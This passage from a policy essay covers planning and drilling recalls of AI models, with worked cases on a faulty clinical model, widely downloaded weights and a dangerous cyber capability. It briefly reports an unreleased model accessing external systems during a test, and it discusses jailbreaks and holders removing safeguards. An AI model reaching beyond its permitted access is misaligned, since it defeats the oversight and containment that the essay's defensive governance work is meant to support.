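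Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly when there is stronger evidence that it is safe. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This approach is the most sensible of the compromises because it leaves most open models alone and concentrates on the few whose release could do irreversible damage. Its weakness is that one developer can publish what another has judged too dangerous. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Until countries agree, each can make its own developers more careful but cannot stop its citizens from downloading a dangerous model published elsewhere.

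## Planning and rehearsing a recall: three worked cases

A developer has to plan a recall before it releases a model, because the recall will depend on contract terms, contact lists and software that are hard to add afterwards. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out one of the first detailed plans, adapted from the way security teams respond to cyberattacks. Staff prepare for an incident, watch for one, respond to it, and then repair the damage and review what happened. The developer can respond by blocking certain users, limiting how much anyone uses the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses or, most drastically, shutting the model down.

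The plan covers only hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues considered its restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. A plan for distributed copies needs much more work on finding the copies, reaching their holders and checking that the copies have stopped running.

### Triggers and the authority to act

A trigger is a finding that obliges the developer to decide whether to recall a model. Developers can take some triggers from documents they already write. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that their most capable models comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must justify each release and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Each condition can serve as a trigger. If a developer justified releasing a model on the grounds that it could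 not break into well-defended systems unaided, a test showing that it can should start the recall procedure. Under the Code, the developer must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers should set thresholds for each measure and keep continuous logs. If thresholds are too low, staff get so many false alarms that they start ignoring them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for shutdown.

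Somebody must be able to act on a trigger at any hour. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. In a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking its users' requests at 1 am. By 5 am the security team has established that there was a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them.

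Company frameworks give more detail about who approves a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes response teams responsible for containing incidents, but its incident section sets no target for recall time.

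A sensible rule is to make stopping a model easier than restarting it. One duty officer could suspend the model alone, while restarting it would require both the head of product and someone with no stake in sales to agree. The *Code of Practice* supports this division, since one way for a company to meet its requirements is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products.

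### Finding copies, warning holders and keeping services running

The developer should keep an inventory of every organisation that holds the weights or passes on access to the model. Each entry should give the location of the machines, the length of any lease and a contact who answers at night. For a published model, the inventory should also list the repositories, known mirrors and known derivatives.

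Customers need an inventory too, because they may not know where they use a model. After the June 2026 shut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings in both test and live systems. It also advised them to find out whether any supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model, and to record when access stopped and what replaced it. The developer can use those records to check its account of the recall.

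O'Brien and colleagues recommend warning safety-critical users first, then other businesses, then individuals. How much detail a notice should give depends on the fault. If a model misreads dosages, the notice should describe the error fully so that doctors can look for past mistakes. If the model has a dangerous capability, a full description might teach an attacker what to do with a copy that is still running. The developer should sign every notice, because a forged one could easily make a hospital switch off a working system.

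Regulators set their own deadlines for reporting incidents. The Code requires a first report within 2 days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a limit of 24 hours for national-security incidents. Holders usually need to be warned before any of these deadlines, since every day of delay adds to the recall time.

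A fallback is easiest to arrange when few products depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, so few products depended on either. For a model in wider use, O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a person, wherever an interruption could do serious harm. They also advise developers to exclude emergencies from any guarantee of uninterrupted service, because a developer that owes customers money for each hour of downtime may restore a dangerous model too early.

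### Proof, appeal and return to service

The plan should specify what will count as proof of recall: request logs and failed test requests for a hosted model, expired leases or signed confirmation that its keys were erased for a sealed model, and signed statements from the holders for a downloaded model.

Deletion can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, prioritises preserving evidence over interpreting it for the first six hours. The developer should therefore keep an encrypted copy of the recalled version, and holders should save their logs before they delete anything.

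Appeals should run while the model is off, because a suspension can be reversed and the harm from leaving the model running might not be. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed letting a US agency restrict models already in use in extreme cases, and suggested several possible limits on that power. The agency might have to go to court for each order. If the danger were imminent, it could impose a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The developer could also ask for a fast judicial review. Anthropic stands to benefit from limits on such orders, but an automatic end date is a good protection against officials who suspend a model and then neglect the case. A hospital or other customer should also be able to appeal, because it may need the model more than the developer does.

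Before the model returns, outsiders should test the repair and check whether it has caused new faults. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and would retire it if no reliable fix exists. Under the *Code of Practice*, the developer must send regulators a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving a serious incident. A public version should also state how long the recall took, the estimated number of copies still running and any harm the recall itself caused.

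### What a drill can measure

A drill should measure how long each copy takes to stop and how many copies the developer fails to reach. The developer can run it with a harmless test model. On a hosted service, staff recall the test model and send requests from accounts in every region until every request fails. At sealed sites, the test model has its own lease, and the key server records when each site carries out the stop order. For published weights, the developer can send a practice notice, count the confirmations and ask some holders to install a replacement.

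Timing should begin with the decision to recall, so the drill includes waking the duty officer and getting any approvals. A useful result might be that half the copies stopped within two hours, 95% stopped within six days, and two sites never responded. The developer should count the copies at those two sites as still running, because otherwise a broken connection would improve the score.

To estimate how many published copies it would miss, a developer can borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a separate team quietly plants 50 test copies on repositories and mirrors, some under new names, and the recall team finds 30 of them. The recall team's chance of finding a copy is then about 60%. If it also finds 12,000 real copies, the estimated total is

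12,000 / 0.6 = 20,000

so about 8,000 copies are missing from its list. With only 50 planted copies, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16,000 to 26,000. The method also assumes that real copies are as easy to find as planted ones. Copies on private machines are much harder to find, so the estimate covers only places that the recall team can search.

Nearly all the volunteers in a drill are cooperative holders, so its results show the best case. The developer should also rehearse under bad conditions, such as on a holiday weekend with the main key server down.

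### Case 1: a faulty clinical model at 40 hospitals

The figures in this case are illustrative. A developer supplies 40 hospitals with an encrypted model that summarises patients' notes on the hospitals' own machines. Thirty-eight of the hospitals hold 7-day key leases. The other two, which are remote and have unreliable connections, hold 30-day leases. A pharmacist discovers that the model sometimes misreads dosages, and the developer stops renewing the leases.

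Even if the developer does nothing else, 38 hospitals will stop within 7 days and the last two within 30. After a week, R is at most 2/40, or 5%. The faulty model could still run for a total of

(38 × 7) + (2 × 30) = 326 hospital-days

The two remote hospitals account for 60 of these hospital-days, or 18%. The developer should telephone them first, because persuading one to stop after a day saves up to 29 hospital-days, compared with six at any other hospital. If the other 38 check in daily, a signed stop order can reach them within a day. Staff at the remote hospitals could carry the order in on a memory stick.

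Stopping that fast may be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could cost lives in some industries. If the summaries vanish during a busy night shift, doctors have to read the full notes, and they may miss an allergy or treat someone late. Let h be the number of harmful errors the faulty model causes per day at one hospital, t the number of days the hospital needs to set up a fallback, and a the number of harmful errors an immediate stop would cause. Stopping at once is safer if

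h · t > a

Suppose the model writes 400 summaries a day, one in 2,000 has a wrong dosage, and staff catch nine out of ten mistakes. Then h is 0.02 harmful errors a day. If the fallback takes three days, waiting causes 0.06 harmful errors. If an immediate stop would cause 0.2 harmful errors, the hospital should wait. But if one summary in 100 has a wrong dosage, h is 0.4 and waiting causes 1.2 harmful errors, so the hospital should stop at once.

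Warning staff about the fault can change the answer. If they then check every dosage and catch 99 mistakes out of 100, waiting causes only 0.12 harmful errors even at the higher error rate, and the hospital has time for an orderly switch. The developer should therefore warn the wards before it sends a stop order, even if warning them takes an hour.

The developer could also replace the model with a version that leaves medicines out of its summaries, so the rest of the service can continue. If a hospital's fallback fails, the developer could grant one short extension of the lease, with a fixed end, if a senior doctor agrees. Leases should expire during the day, when more staff are available.

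### Case 2: 100,000 downloaded copies

The figures here are also illustrative. A developer has published a general-purpose model, and people hold 100,000 copies. The developer discovers that the model encourages self-harm in some long conversations and releases a corrected version. As before, p is the chance that the recall reaches a copy, and q is the chance that the copy then stops.

| Holders | Share of copies | p | q | Copies still running |
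|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 80% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 11,600 |
| Inattentive | 19% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 16,150 |
| Unwilling | 1% | Any value | 0 | 1,000 |
| All | 100% | | | 28,750 |

The formula gives R = 0.116 + 0.1615 + 0.01 = 0.2875. Inattentive holders have fewer than a fifth of the copies but more than half of those still running after the recall.

Even so, the developer should begin with the cooperative holders. Reaching one more percentage point of their copies stops another 760 copies, because most of these holders act on the notice. The same improvement among inattentive holders stops only 95. But the developer already reaches 90% of the cooperative holders' copies, so it can gain at most 10 more percentage points there.

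| Change from the original recall | Copies still running |
|---|---|
| None | 28,750 |
| Reach 99% of cooperative holders' copies | 21,910 |
| Reach 70% of inattentive holders' copies | 24,950 |
| Reach 70% of inattentive holders' copies, and 90% of those stop | 19,630 |
| Reach every copy | 14,500 |
| Reach every copy, and all but the unwilling holders' copies stop | 1,000 |

The developer can reach more cooperative holders by asking each company for a shared address that several people read, and by sending a second notice to anyone who has not replied. Inattentive holders are more likely to see a warning inside the software they use, so the makers of popular programs for running models could add one that appears whenever somebody loads the recalled file.

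Even if notice reaches every holder, 14,500 copies keep running because some holders don't act on it. The developer therefore also has to make stopping easier. A replacement that installs with one click and works with the holder's existing software should raise q, and so should a clear statement of what the fault has done to people. Raising both p and q has the largest effect among inattentive holders. In that group, raising p alone from 0.3 to 0.7 stops 3,800 more copies, raising q alone from 0.5 to 0.9 stops 2,280 more, and doing both stops 9,120 more.

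None of this affects the last 1%, because unwilling holders have a q of zero. Cloud companies could stop some of these holders' copies without the holders' consent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies help identify who is running a harmful model and keep a direct line to the authorities. If cloud companies stopped a fifth of the unwilling holders' copies, 800 would remain.

For this fault, that may be acceptable, but the developer should still find out whether one of those copies powers a popular companion app.

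### Case 3: a dangerous cyber capability

In the third case, again with illustrative figures, a developer learns three months after release that its model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This capability would put the model in the highest of the three cyber risk tiers in OpenAI's framework, so the any-copy test applies.

The table compares four ways the developer could have released the model. Each row assumes a 1% chance that someone has already stolen the developer's own copy, and treats all the risks as independent.

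| Release route | Further assumption | Recall time | Chance that no unrestrained copy remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer and two partners | All three obey the recall | Hours | 99% |
| Sealed, in five guarded data centres | 0.1% chance of extraction at each | Up to 1 day, with 24-hour leases | 98.5% |
| Sealed, at 40 customers' own sites | 1% chance of extraction at each | Up to 7 days, with 7-day leases | 66% |
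| Open, with a tamper-resistant safeguard | 1,000 unwilling holders, each with a 1% chance of removing it | No limit | Less than 0.01% |

The assumptions in the last row favour open release. A copy counts as restrained while its safeguard holds, and the safeguard is assumed to cover a capability nobody knew about at release. Even so, at least one of 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

Hosting does best, and it also lets the developer choose a milder measure if the problem is a jailbreak rather than the whole model. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale to guide that choice. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others could learn the method. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind the June order would have scored low on the first measure. A developer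 might respond to a low total by adding a new classifier, while a high total would justify an immediate shutdown. The developer should not be the only one scoring jailbreaks of its own model, especially when a high score would mean taking its best-selling model off the market.

The host also has to decide whether to keep the model available to trusted customers, such as teams defending power grids. O'Brien and colleagues describe another invented example, in which a company considers this but ends everyone's access because attackers might break into the trusted accounts. Keeping access for a few customers makes sense only if their accounts are very well protected and the host monitors how they use the model.

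On these assumptions, five guarded data centres are nearly as safe as hosting, and they let customers keep their data private from the developer. The 40 customer sites are much riskier, mainly because each customer can open its own machines.

If a rival has a model with the same capability, recalling only one of them achieves little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an information-sharing agreement that covers dangerous capabilities, though Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) finds the details of its use unclear. The developer should warn the others privately before it announces the recall.

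The developer can avoid most of this difficulty by releasing the model in stages, which the *Code of Practice* lists as an example of a safety measure. In this case, three months of hosted access would have been enough to discover the capability before anyone could download the model.

### Choosing a release route

A developer choosing a release route doesn't know which fault it will find, so it should plan for the worst one it cannot reasonably rule out. It should also assume that a public download will reach some people who are unwilling to cooperate with a recall. The lease lengths in the table reflect a trade-off, since a longer lease allows longer offline use but can make a recall slower.

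| Worst plausible fault | Likely holders | Need for offline use | Suggested route | How to recall the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors that users can easily notice | Anyone | Any | Open weights | Publish a notice and a corrected version |
| Serious harm that grows with use | Cooperative or inattentive | None | Hosted access | Switch to a tested fallback |
| Serious harm that grows with use | Cooperative or inattentive | Up to a few days | Sealed model with a 7-day lease | Warn users, then send a stop order |
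| Serious harm that grows with use | Cooperative, at remote sites | Several weeks | Sealed model with a 30-day lease | Telephone each site and deliver the stop order by hand |
| Serious harm that grows with use | The general public | Permanent | Open weights, only if the harm from the copies left running would be tolerable | Notify holders, repositories and software makers |
| Dangerous capability | Vetted organisations | None | Hosted access, with strong account security | Shut off all access, then restore it selectively |
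| Dangerous capability | Vetted organisations that must keep their data private | Up to a day | Sealed model in a few guarded data centres, with leases of 24 hours or less | Stop renewing leases and inspect the machines |
| Dangerous capability | Vetted organisations | More than a day | No release of this model; supply a less capable one | No recall needed for the dangerous model |
| Dangerous capability | The general public | Any | No download; hosted access only if the safeguards withstand outside testing | Shut off all access |
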